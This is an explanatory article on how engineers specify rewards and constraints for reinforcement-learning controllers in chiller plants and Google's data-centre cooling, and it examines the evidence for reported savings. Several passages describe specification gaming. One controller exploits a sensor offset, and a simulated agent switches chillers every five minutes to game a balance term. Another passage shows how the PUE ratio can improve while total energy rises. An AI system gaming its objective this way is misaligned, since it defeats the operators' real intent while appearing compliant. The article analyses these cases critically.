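# Objectives and unexpected strategies in reinforcement learning controllers running real plants

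## How a plant controller is told what to do

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it find the actions that earn the highest total score over time. Over the past decade, companies have tried it on chemical units, coal-fired boilers, server halls and the cooling plants of large buildings. Engineers first had to write down what they wanted from each plant in a form that software could optimise. Some of the controllers ran their plants in ways the operators had not foreseen, and whether that was good depended greatly on how closely the written goal matched the real one.

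One example is the cooling plant of a large building. A machine called a chiller cools water, and pumps send that water around the building to take heat out of the air. The chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, the condenser water, which a cooling tower outside cools by evaporation. The chiller, pumps and tower fans all use electricity, and the operators want to use as little of it as possible while keeping the water cold enough.

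### Control loops, planning and learning

A setpoint is the value a controller is meant to hold, such as 7 °C for the chilled water leaving a plant. A simple feedback loop holds it. If the sensor reads 8 °C, the loop computes an error of one degree, and the chiller increases its cooling until the error is gone. Most of these loops are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which calculate the correction from the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), they dominate the chemical industry because most plants run close to a steady state, where a linear approximation of the process is good enough. PID controllers handle limits poorly, since an engineer can keep a reactor below its maximum temperature only indirectly, by tuning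 the loop well. They also hold the setpoint they are given even when conditions make a different one better.

Something else has to choose the target. In commercial chiller plants, this is usually a rule-based program that switches machines on and off and assigns the setpoints. Its rules come from past experience and basic physics, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. The baseline controller is whatever ran the plant before the learned controller was installed and takes over again when the learned controller is off. It may be a rule-based program, a set of PID loops or a human operator.

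Model predictive control (MPC) is the established way to improve on fixed rules. At every step, the software uses a mathematical model of the plant to search for the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted cost over the next stretch of time, without breaking any stated limit. It applies the first command, takes new readings and solves the problem again. RL does most of its computing beforehand, when a training algorithm adjusts a policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into commands) based on the rewards from earlier commands. Luo and colleagues say this appeals to building owners because nobody has to develop and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. The controller still needs predictions, but it can learn to make them from plant records.

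RL is not better than model predictive control (MPC) by default. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies that compare the two on practical problems. In most of the studies with a good model, MPC did better, by less than 4% of running cost in two cases and by 16% in a third. RL did better in some studies where the model was poor, but the MPC controllers in those studies did not use the techniques designed for poor models. MPC also handles limits routinely, while RL struggles with them.

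A learned controller can work at either of two levels. It can replace the PID loop and directly move valves and set motor speeds, or it can choose setpoints for the PID loops to hold. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call the lower level regulatory control and the upper one setpoint scheduling, where the aims are economic. In the cooling plant, a setpoint controller might adjust the water temperature setpoint every five minutes or so, for example from 7 °C to 8 °C, while the PID loop makes the second-by-second corrections. A poor choice then gives the building slightly warm water for a while. A controller that moves the valves directly has more freedom, but there is no loop beneath it to compensate for its mistakes.

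### State, action, reward, horizon and constraint

At either level, engineers have to describe the task in the same few terms. The state is the set of readings the controller receives at one moment, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. An action is a set of commands, such as a chilled-water setpoint and the number of pumps to run. The reward is the number the controller has to maximise. In the chiller plants of Luo and colleagues, it was minus the energy the plant used in the last five minutes, so using less energy gave a higher reward. The horizon is how far ahead the controller adds up rewards when comparing actions. A constraint is a limit the controller must respect even if that lowers its reward.

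Put together, and with the notation slightly simplified, their problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ for all } t,\qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $T$ the horizon. The objective is an expectation, $\mathbb{E}$, because weather and demand are uncertain, so the policy can only do well on average. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice, Luo and colleagues set it to 1 and cut the sum off after a fixed time, which facility managers found easier to understand.

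The first limit after "subject to" is an action constraint, which the software can enforce directly. If a chiller's setpoint may not exceed 10 °C, the software discards every candidate command above 10 °C. The second is an observation constraint, which limits what the sensors $s$ will read later, up to its own horizon $T_c$. For example, the function $c$ might be the highest water temperature over the next quarter of an hour, and the limit $u$ might be 7 °C. No one can guarantee in advance that the water will stay within that limit, since the afternoon may be hot or a crowd may arrive suddenly. The controller has to predict the reading and discard the actions that it predicts will break the limit. Luo and colleagues, who wrote 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints, added a safety margin. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the spread between them counted against the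 action. With such a margin, a forecast of 6.8 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C counts as 7.1 °C, which exceeds the 7 °C limit.

Constraints also differ in how strict they are. The standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, limits only the average total of violations over many runs. Bloor and colleagues point out that any single run can therefore break the limit, while process plants typically need the limit to hold at every moment, both during and after training. A chance constraint, which must hold with a stated probability such as 99%, falls between the two.

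### One choice, scored two ways

Engineers can put a limit into the reward instead of imposing it as a constraint. A weighted reward adds several goals together, each multiplied by a number that sets its relative importance. Suppose the cooling plant has two options. Option A uses 100 kW and leaves the water 1 °C above its limit. Option B uses 110 kW and keeps the water within the limit. If the engineers set a penalty of $w$ kilowatts for each degree above the limit, A scores $-(100 + w)$ and B scores $-110$.

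| Option | Power | Degrees above limit | Score with $w = 5$ | Score with $w = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 kW | 1 °C | −105 | −115 |
| B | 110 kW | 0 °C | −110 | −110 |

The controller selects A if the penalty is below 10 kW per degree and B if it is above 10. A constraint instead removes A before scoring, so the controller selects B, even if B uses 150 kW.

A penalty above 10 protects the limit for this pair of options, but the penalty needed changes with the weather. On a humid day the last degree of cooling might take 25 kW, and a penalty of 15, which was enough in mild weather, would then lead the controller to choose the warm water. A very large penalty can make the controller use a lot of power to avoid a small risk. At 1,000 kW per degree, a 5% chance of overshooting by one degree carries an expected penalty of 50 points, so the controller will use up to 50 kW to avoid it.

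Practitioners report that these numbers are hard to find. Luo and colleagues knew that their plants could tolerate small violations, but found it very hard to get anyone to put a value on a violation. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) write that tuning rewards by hand takes several rounds and leaves them open to exploitation by the learner. Their tests used video game characters, so they support the point about plants only by analogy.

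There is a deeper reason why weights and constraints are not interchangeable. Suppose the building manager allows the water to exceed its limit by half a degree on average. The way to comply that uses the least power is to run A half the time and B half the time, for an average of 105 kW. No fixed penalty makes the controller prefer that mixture. With a penalty below 10 it always selects A, and above 10 it always selects B. At exactly 10 every mixture scores −110, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the one that complies. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the general problem, which is that even with ideal conversion factors between the goals, the merged reward has other best solutions, and these may break the original limits. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a class of goals, including constrained problems, cannot in general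 be written as one fixed reward on states and actions. That result bears on the "reward hypothesis", which says that maximising the expected sum of a single number captures everything we mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, quotes the hypothesis from the computer scientist Richard Sutton and sets out the conditions under which it holds, without giving a plain yes or no.

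Constraints can conflict and leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose the manager adds a second limit, that the plant may never draw more than 105 kW. Option A breaks the temperature limit and option B breaks the power limit, so the controller can choose neither. A weighted reward would still have picked one, by breaking whichever limit had the lighter penalty, perhaps without anyone noticing. A constrained controller needs a fallback, which is usually to hand the plant back to the baseline controller until somebody works out which limit is really necessary.

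### Why energy is easy to score

Energy use is an unusually good basis for a reward because meters measure it every few minutes in a single unit, and it can be summed over time. Luo and colleagues call it a natural reward function. Engineers still have to decide which meters to include. If the reward covered only the chiller, a controller could improve its score by shifting work to the tower fans without saving the building any energy.

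Feedback on product quality tends to come late. In batch processes, which are common in pharmaceuticals, the main measure is usually the quality or yield of the finished batch, and by then the controller has taken a long series of actions with no indication of which ones helped. Engineers can add intermediate rewards, but Bloor and colleagues warn that these may steer the policy towards inferior strategies. Product value also tends to drop sharply when quality falls short of a specification. Product that just misses its purity limit is off-spec, which means that the plant cannot sell it as intended, and a reward that declines smoothly with purity does not reflect this sudden loss of value.

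Comfort is hard to weigh against energy use. Building standards give a range of temperature and humidity, but there is no agreed figure for how many kilowatts of savings would justify a slightly stuffy office. The chiller project avoided the question by treating the building managers' limits as constraints. Its claim that occupants stayed as comfortable as before therefore depends on how well those limits reflect comfort.

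The controller compared actions over a 15-minute horizon, which is too short to capture most wear on the equipment. Mineral scale and dirt degrade a chiller over months or years, and switching a chiller off and on again does almost no harm within 15 minutes. The engineers therefore added a rule that chillers could not cycle more than once every two hours. They also did not let the controller choose the order in which the chillers start, because balancing their running hours meant planning weeks ahead.

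### Three things that look alike from the control room

When a learned controller sends a setpoint that nobody on the shift would have chosen, and its software forecasts a saving, there are three quite different explanations.

An unexpected strategy may be a better one that nobody had tried. The controller of Luo and colleagues often set a lower target temperature for the condenser water than the baseline rules did. Colder water requires more power for the tower fans but less for the chillers, so total power can fall. The evidence for this is a handful of operating points with similar weather and load, in which colder water went with lower total power. Cooling engineers already understand this trade-off, but the old rules set it only coarsely.

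The controller may instead have found a gap in its specification, the reward, constraints, permitted actions and horizon that are its only information about what people want. If the only limit is on the water temperature at the plant's outlet, the controller can slow the pumps and reduce the electricity bill while keeping the outlet at 7 °C, even though the far floors of the building then receive too little water. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a stronger algorithm is more likely to find such a solution. Most of their examples come from games and simulated robots.

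The third explanation is a model error. Suppose the software forecasts that option C will draw 90 kW and keep the water within its limit, but the plant then draws 115 kW. The forecast was wrong, even though the objective was stated correctly. Such errors are more common than one might expect because the controller searches through very many candidates (up to 100,000 at each step in the chiller plants) and selects the one with the best forecast. This favours actions whose energy use the model underestimates. Bloor and colleagues describe the same effect in controllers trained only on recorded data. An early model in the chiller project had a cruder defect. It predicted energy use quite well but ignored the proposed actions entirely, because those actions had hardly ever varied under the old rules and the model could not learn their effects from the records.

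Meter readings can reveal model errors, given enough days of comparable weather, but not a gap in the specification. In that case the saving is real and every written limit holds, so someone has to check whatever the specification left out. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome surprises and gaming on one spectrum and say they know of no objective way to tell them apart. They also count the training environment as part of the specification, so by their definition a robot that exploits a bug in its simulator is gaming too. For a working plant, treating model error separately is more practical, because fixing it takes better data rather than a better-written goal.

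In one episode at the chiller plants, a limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C) applied to a sensor on the shared supply pipe, and the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply sensor to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered, and they are right if the chiller's sensor was the one out of calibration. If the supply sensor had been the faulty one, the same command would have sent out water 2 °F too warm while satisfying every written constraint.

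## Google's data centre cooling, 2016 to 2018

Google's data centres hold thousands of servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. According to Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, the company's work on learned cooling control began as a side project. Jim Gao, an engineer, applied machine learning to the data centres' operating records during the time Google let its staff spend outside their official jobs.

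Gao trained a neural network to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with a PUE of 1.12 uses 0.12 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit that goes to the computers. The network had 19 inputs, such as server load, humidity and the number of cooling towers running, and learned from about two years of readings. *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* reports that its predictions were off by 0.004 on average. Engineers could then estimate the effect of a change before they tried it. The network predicted that making the cooling water 3 °F (about 1.7 °C) warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005. Three weeks of running the plant that way confirmed the gain for periods when the towers cooled the site without chillers.

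### From recommendations to direct control

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then joined the project. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system of three groups of neural networks. One group predicted average future PUE. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within the operating limits. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

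Evans and Gao report that in a live test the system cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead by 15%. The second figure is smaller because overhead also includes electrical losses and other things that cooling does not affect. If the site had started at a PUE of 1.12, Google's average in 2013, the 15% cut would have lowered its PUE to about 1.10 and saved 1.6% of its electricity. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported the 15% as an improvement in PUE itself. That would put the same site at 0.95, which is impossible because a site cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

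PUE is also an imperfect objective because it is a ratio, and Gao had already noted that it does not show total energy use. For example, if the computers draw 100 kW and everything else draws 12 kW, PUE is 1.12. If the controller lets the air get warmer, the fans inside the servers may speed up, and their power usually counts as computing power. If the computers then draw 110 kW and everything else still draws 12 kW, PUE improves to 1.11 even though the site uses 10 kW more.

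*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators prompted the move to direct control. The operators said that the recommendations had taught them some useful practices but took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, a new controller was running the cooling directly in several data centres. It made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, far more than anyone would want to review by hand. The change also removed a check, because operators had been able to ignore a recommendation that looked wrong but now had to notice the problem and step in.

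### The five-minute cycle

In each cycle, the plant sends a snapshot from thousands of sensors to the controller in the cloud. Neural networks predict the future energy use and temperature that would result from different combinations of settings, of which there are billions. The software removes actions that it predicts will break a safety constraint or whose predictions are too uncertain. It then sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before applying it.

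Gamble and Gao give no equations, but their description corresponds roughly to

$$a_t=\arg\min_{a}\;\hat E(s_t,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(s_t,a)\le u,\qquad \sigma(s_t,a)\le\sigma_{\max}$$

Here $\hat E$ is the predicted future energy use if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s_t$, $\hat c$ is the predicted temperatures and other readings that must stay within limits, and $u$ is those limits. The last condition removes any action whose uncertainty $\sigma$ is above a cutoff.

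The controller's only objective was to reduce energy use, so the operators had to write everything else they cared about as constraints. Gamble and Gao mention a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote, but do not publish the list or the limits. They do not mention the water that the towers evaporate or the wear on machines. If the constraints left these out, the controller could have saved electricity by using more water or wearing the machines out faster. Constraints also do not favour a wider margin over a narrower one. If the limit for a server hall is 27 °C, then 26.9 °C is as acceptable as 24 °C, and the controller will choose the higher temperature whenever that takes less energy.

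The company admitted that it had given up some energy savings for safety by confining the controller to a narrower operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. Suppose a plant can safely supply water at 15 °C to 24 °C, but the controller may only choose between 18 °C and 21 °C. On a day when 16 °C would use the least energy, it must choose 18 °C and use more. In return, the controller stays near conditions in which the plant has often run, where its predictions are likely to be better. Gao had warned in the earlier paper that accuracy may fall where data are scarce. A narrow range also makes unexpected behaviour less likely, whether helpful or harmful.

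Gamble and Gao do not say how much more energy the data centres used because of this caution. Subtracting the 30% improvement they report from the 2016 figure of 40% would not show this, because the two figures use different measures and baselines.

### More machines, each running slower

One practice the operators had learned from the recommendations was to spread the cooling load over more equipment. For fans and pumps, this saves power because of a rule of thumb called the cube law. The flow through a fan is proportional to its speed, but the power it needs is proportional to the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed. Each ideally draws $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$ of full power, so together they draw a quarter. With $n$ fans at $1/n$ of full speed, the total is $n\times(1/n)^3=1/n^2$ of one fan's full power.

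Real machines also have losses that do not shrink with speed, so running more machines eventually stops saving energy. The table is calculated for a fan that needs 100 kW at full speed and loses another 5 kW whenever it is on.

| Fans running | Speed of each | Power by the cube law | Fixed losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 kW | 5 kW | 105 kW |
| 2 | 50% | 25 kW | 10 kW | 35 kW |
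| 3 | 33% | 11 kW | 15 kW | 26 kW |
| 4 | 25% | 6 kW | 20 kW | 26 kW |
| 5 | 20% | 4 kW | 25 kW | 29 kW |

The law predicts no saving for machines that cannot slow down. Gao found that running more pumps at a fixed speed used more energy. The law also overstates the saving for a pump that has to lift water, because the height stays the same however slowly the pump turns. Chillers do not follow the law either, since they become much less efficient at low load, and in Gao's model PUE rose when more of them were running.

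Gamble and Gao do not say which equipment shared the load. It was probably not the chillers, because Luo and colleagues note that their controller, unlike Google's, had to manage several chillers.

It is also unclear how new the idea was. In written answers for Trellis' 2018 article *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said that engineers had not thought of spreading the load. Yet his paper, which Google released in 2014, had used the cube law to explain why running more cooling towers saves energy. The operators may have been surprised by how far the system took the idea, or by its use on other equipment, but at least one Google engineer already knew the principle.

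Gao gave Trellis another example, reducing the flow of water that carries heat away when conventional logic would increase it. The cube law makes this plausible too. Cutting the flow by 20% cuts a pump's ideal power roughly in half, since $0.8^3$ is 0.51. The water then has to warm up by 10 °C instead of 8 °C to remove the same heat. Whether that is acceptable depends on how warm the hottest servers get, so doing this safely requires suitable temperature limits and reliable sensors.

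### Colder water in winter

The direct controller also found an unexpected strategy. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, told Gamble and Gao that it had learned to use winter conditions to "produce colder than normal water", which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. Gamble and Gao do not say which water he meant, how cold it was, how much energy the strategy saved or how anyone checked this.

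Fuenffinger could have meant any of several kinds of water in the plant Gao's paper describes. Process water cools the server floor, condenser water carries heat to the towers, and chilled water helps when the towers cannot do enough alone. If Fuenffinger meant process water, the saving could come from the pumps. Water that arrives at 16 °C instead of 18 °C and leaves at 26 °C warms by 10 °C instead of 8 °C, so the plant can remove the same heat with 20% less water. The winter strategy and the reduced flow might then be the same strategy, although neither Gao nor Fuenffinger connects them.

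Colder condenser water would save energy by reducing the power the chillers need. But at the plant in Gao's paper, the chillers started only when the cooling towers were at full capacity, which happened in summer. If the later sites worked the same way, there would have been little chiller power to save in winter. Process water therefore seems the more likely interpretation.

Using colder water to save energy is also the opposite of Gao's earlier finding that warmer water saved energy. Both can be right, because the tower fans use a lot of energy for each extra degree of cooling in mild weather but very little in freezing weather. However, making the water colder in winter increases the risk of ice in the towers. Gao writes that when the towers were at risk of icing, the plant sometimes used dry coolers, which exchange heat with the outside air through a closed loop and are less efficient.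 Gamble and Gao do not say whether the controller's constraints covered icing.

### Which safeguards could catch a bad strategy?

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Some could detect a bad strategy, while others only limit the damage after something else has detected it.

| Mechanism | What it can detect | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Actions whose effects the networks cannot predict confidently | Removes them before selection |
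| Two-layer verification | Commands that break a written limit | Blocks them in the cloud or on site |
| Continuous monitoring | A safety constraint that the controller has broken | Nothing by itself |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection, but not a bad strategy | Nothing by itself |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Nothing by itself | Ends AI control after a violation |
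| Smooth transfer during failover | Nothing | Prevents sudden changes to the plant |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Nothing | Keep the plant running without the AI |
| Human override | Anything a person notices | Replaces the AI's commands |

Uncertainty estimation is the main defence against model error, but it works only if the estimated uncertainty is high when the predictions are wrong. Networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake with high confidence. Verification and monitoring enforce only written limits, so they cannot reveal a gap in the specification. If the controller saved energy by making a pump vibrate, and nobody had set a limit on vibration, only a person who noticed the vibration or the unusual way the plant was running could stop it.

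One brief account of operators examining a strange decision appears in Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), which summarises a report by the trade publication Data Center Knowledge. During a tornado watch at a data centre in the American Midwest, the AI changed the cooling plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive. When they looked more closely, the change reportedly turned out to be right for saving energy in those conditions. The summary does not identify the settings. Saving energy is a narrow test during a tornado watch, when operators might reasonably prefer to use more electricity and keep some cooling in reserve. A controller scored on energy is not rewarded for keeping that reserve, so a constraint would have to require it.

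### How strong is the evidence for the savings?

Gamble and Gao report that the direct controller improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. They measure efficiency in kilowatts of power used per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kW. A lower figure is better, so a 30% improvement would take a plant from 0.50 to 0.35 kW per ton. Gamble and Gao do not say which machines the kilowatts include. This matters for the winter strategy, because a figure that covers only the plant outside might not include a saving on the server floor.

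The baseline was the data centres' performance before AI control, so the controller's effect is hard to isolate. Weather, server load and equipment change, and Gamble and Gao do not explain how they corrected for them. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, which would normally even out the seasons, but the controller had been running by itself for only nine months. They attribute the growing improvement to the training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. Engineers may also have improved the software in those months.

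Evans and Gao show a day in the 2016 test on which PUE dropped when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. This is good evidence that the system had an effect, but one day of data is not enough to tell how large the effect was over a year.

Neither post included an outside measurement. Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method, but it seems never to have appeared. When Luo and colleagues described DeepMind's later work in 2022, they still cited the 2018 blog post for the data centre controller. Lazic and colleagues, who documented a separate Google cooling controller in 2018, criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) nevertheless calls the claim the industry's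 best-known benchmark, though it warns that such savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

It is not clear whether the 2018 controller is still running. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) describes a Google system that adjusts cooling every five minutes as in live use, but gives no source. Google lists AI for optimising cooling plants among the topics of its 2025 podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, but the episode's description does not identify the system. Google probably still uses AI for cooling in some form, but these sources do not establish that it still uses the 2018 controller.

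### Is it reinforcement learning?

Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL). Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centre cooling as confirmed RL unless a public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. By contrast, Luo and colleagues, who had access to DeepMind's own work, call the core RL algorithm they used in commercial buildings "similar" to the one in Google's data centres.

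A predictive controller calculates $\hat E$, the predicted energy use, by simulating a sequence of commands step by step. In the kind of RL that Luo and colleagues use, a network directly estimates how much energy the plant will use over the whole period if the controller takes one action now and then carries on as usual. The network learns this from records of what followed similar actions. Once the controller takes over from the old rules, "as usual" comes to mean its own behaviour. Retraining on the new records then changes the estimates, which change the controller's next choices, in a repeating cycle called policy iteration.

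The system Gamble and Gao describe fits the term "reinforcement learning" (RL) fairly well. Its networks predict future energy use directly from a proposed action, and they say it improves as it collects more data. But a predictive controller with a learned model could also improve with more data, and they do not explain how the networks were retrained or how far ahead they looked. The term is also used loosely. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) includes a data centre controller under RL even though it describes the method as model predictive control.

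The 2018 controller probably used RL, based on DeepMind's later statement, but the public description has too little detail to confirm it. The case is weaker for the 2016 system, which learned from past operating records and left people to carry out its recommendations. The software searched for the lowest predicted energy use within the written limits, so it could find the same kinds of unexpected strategy whether or not it used RL.

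## Two commercial chiller plants

Google and DeepMind published far more about their next cooling project than about the data centres. With Trane, the building-systems company, they used a learned controller to run two working chiller plants. One cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other serves a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues report energy savings of about 9% and 13% over Trane's own control rules. They also publish the list of actions, the algorithm and its settings, and describe many things that went wrong.

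Controlling these plants was harder than cooling a data centre. A data centre gives off heat at a fairly steady rate, while a shopping centre's cooling load rises and falls with its crowds. The plants also had several chillers to coordinate, which increased both the number of possible commands and the number of limits on them.

### How the plant makes cold water

A chiller plant cools water and sends it to coils elsewhere in the building. Fans blow air over the coils, which cools the air and condenses moisture out of it. The water might leave the plant at 45 °F (7 °C) and come back at 55 °F (13 °C).

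Inside the chiller, a refrigerant evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the returning water. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hot enough to pass that heat to the condenser water in the second loop, which runs to the cooling tower. The compressor needs more power when the chilled water has to be colder or the condenser water is warmer, because it has to move the heat across a larger temperature difference.

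The tower has to get rid of the compressor's energy as well as the building's heat. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulator of such a plant, which they checked against records from a large commercial site in the United States. Leaving out small losses, their energy balance is

$$Q_{\text{tower}} = Q_{\text{building}} + W_{\text{compressor}}$$

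A building load of 500 tons is about 1,760 kW of heat. If the compressor draws 300 kW, the tower has to remove about 2,060 kW.

Evaporation can cool the water only as far as the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth in moving air. This temperature is well below the air temperature on a dry day and close to it on a humid one. Faster fans bring the water closer to this limit, but each further degree takes more fan power than the last. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the compressors and use outside air to cool the water instead, which engineers call free cooling.

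### Twelve actions and 83 limits

Every five minutes the controller received 50 readings, which the engineers had picked from 176 available, and proposed values for 12 settings. At one of the two sites these were:

| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three settings) | 40 to 52 °F each |
| Number of chillers running their compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
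| Temperature of the water leaving the towers | 40 to 100 °F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of condenser water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled water pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Number of chilled water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |

The reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes. Only the limits accounted for the comfort of the people in the building, with 59 on the commands and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. The building's own control system ran further safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the machines.

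Some of the limits were simple, such as a ceiling on one water temperature. Others depended on several readings at once. Luo and colleagues give this example, in which $t_1$ is a temperature and the other letters stand for measurements or for values that the facility manager chose:

$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\!\big(h_1,\;\min(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2))\big)\Big)$$

They do not say what the letters stand for, but the formula looks like a reset schedule, a rule that lets the water run warmer when the weather is mild. Suppose $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, and the target falls from 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside to 44 °F when it is 80 °F outside. At 70 °F outside, the target is 47 °F. The formula adds 3 degrees of tolerance, so the water may reach 50 °F if that is below the absolute ceiling $h_3$. A facility manager applies a rule like this without thinking of it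 as algebra, but someone had to write it as a formula for the software.

### Choosing one command

The controller, called BCOOLER, had about a minute to make each decision. It first listed candidate combinations of settings. Even with only four values for each of the seven continuous settings, combining them with every combination of the five whole-number settings would give about seven million candidates. The software built each candidate one setting at a time and dropped any partial combination that broke an action constraint, which left up to 100,000. Most were close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few were further away.

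Ten neural networks then forecast, for every candidate, the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each limited reading. Writing $\mu$ for the average of the ten forecasts and $\sigma$ for their spread, the software kept only the candidates with

$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$$

for every upper limit $u$, and from those it normally took the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use. The engineers set $\alpha$ to 1. Three invented candidates show the effect, with a limit of 45 °F on the supply water:

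| Candidate | Forecast power | Spread | Forecast peak water temperature | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 kW | 5 kW | 44.5 °F | 0.2 °F | Counts as 405 kW, chosen |
| B | 390 kW | 25 kW | 44.4 °F | 0.3 °F | Counts as 415 kW |
| C | 380 kW | 10 kW | 44.8 °F | 0.4 °F | Counts as 45.2 °F, discarded |

Candidate B has the better average forecast than A, but the networks disagree about it, so the controller passes it over.

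If the controller always chose this way, it would never find out whether B was any good. It therefore explored in 5% of decisions, about 14 a day. In those decisions, it reversed the sign of the spread, so that A counted as 395 kW and B as 365 kW, and chose at random, with lower values more likely to be picked. Candidate C remained excluded because the limits also applied to exploration. The exploratory commands presumably used some extra energy, which the savings figures take into account.

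Each day the software retrained the networks on all the data up to about the previous midnight, and the improved forecasts changed the next day's choices. This is the cycle of policy iteration that public accounts of Google's data centre controller left unclear.

### Why the engineers rejected penalties

Nobody could tell the engineers how large the penalty for a small violation should be, and no software could guarantee that future sensor readings would stay within strict limits. As a compromise, Luo and colleagues filtered out actions that were forecast to break the limits. This kept readings within the limits whenever the forecasts were right, and they made corrections by hand when the forecasts were wrong.

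The choice also affected which kind of algorithm the engineers used. Many RL systems train a second network that outputs a command directly. To make such a network respect 83 interacting limits, the engineers would have had to tune the weight of each one against energy use. They instead searched through candidate commands, which was slower but avoided this tuning.

Several of the same engineers did try a weighted reward in simulation. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a controller to run one of two chillers at a time, swap them every few hours so that they wore evenly, keep the building within its temperature range and save energy. After a search over possible weights, they settled on

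$$R = 30h^5 - 25\,\mathbb{1}(n\neq 1) + 4p^2 - 2c^2$$

Here $h$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly the two chillers have shared the running time so far. The second term is a penalty that applies whenever the number of running chillers, $n$, is not one. The energy score $p$ is at most 1 and falls as power rises, and $c$ is the size of any temperature violation.

One of the learning algorithms learned to score well by switching the chillers on and off every five minutes, because the reward weighted the balance term much more heavily than the energy term. A controller that runs the first chiller for four hours earns nothing from the balance term during that time, because the second has not run at all. Swapping every five minutes earns close to 1,400 points over the same four hours, while the energy term can add at most 192. Such frequent switching would damage real chillers. A two-level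 controller, in which one part decided when to swap and another adjusted temperatures, scored slightly lower but used 10% less energy.

Wong and colleagues had tried penalising frequent switching, but the agents then struggled to learn anything useful. None of this happened in a real plant. In the live trials, the two-hour limit on cycling prevented the behaviour.

### Writing the limits, then rewriting them

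The facility managers knew their plants well, but they had never had to write down everything that must not happen. They could easily say whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but it was harder to list every such situation beforehand in a form that software could check. The first list came out of long discussions between the managers, Trane and the developers, and it needed corrections once the controller was running.

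Some repairs began when conflicting limits ruled out every command the controller could give. The engineers identified the limits responsible, and Trane and the managers then had to work out which of those limits the plant needed.

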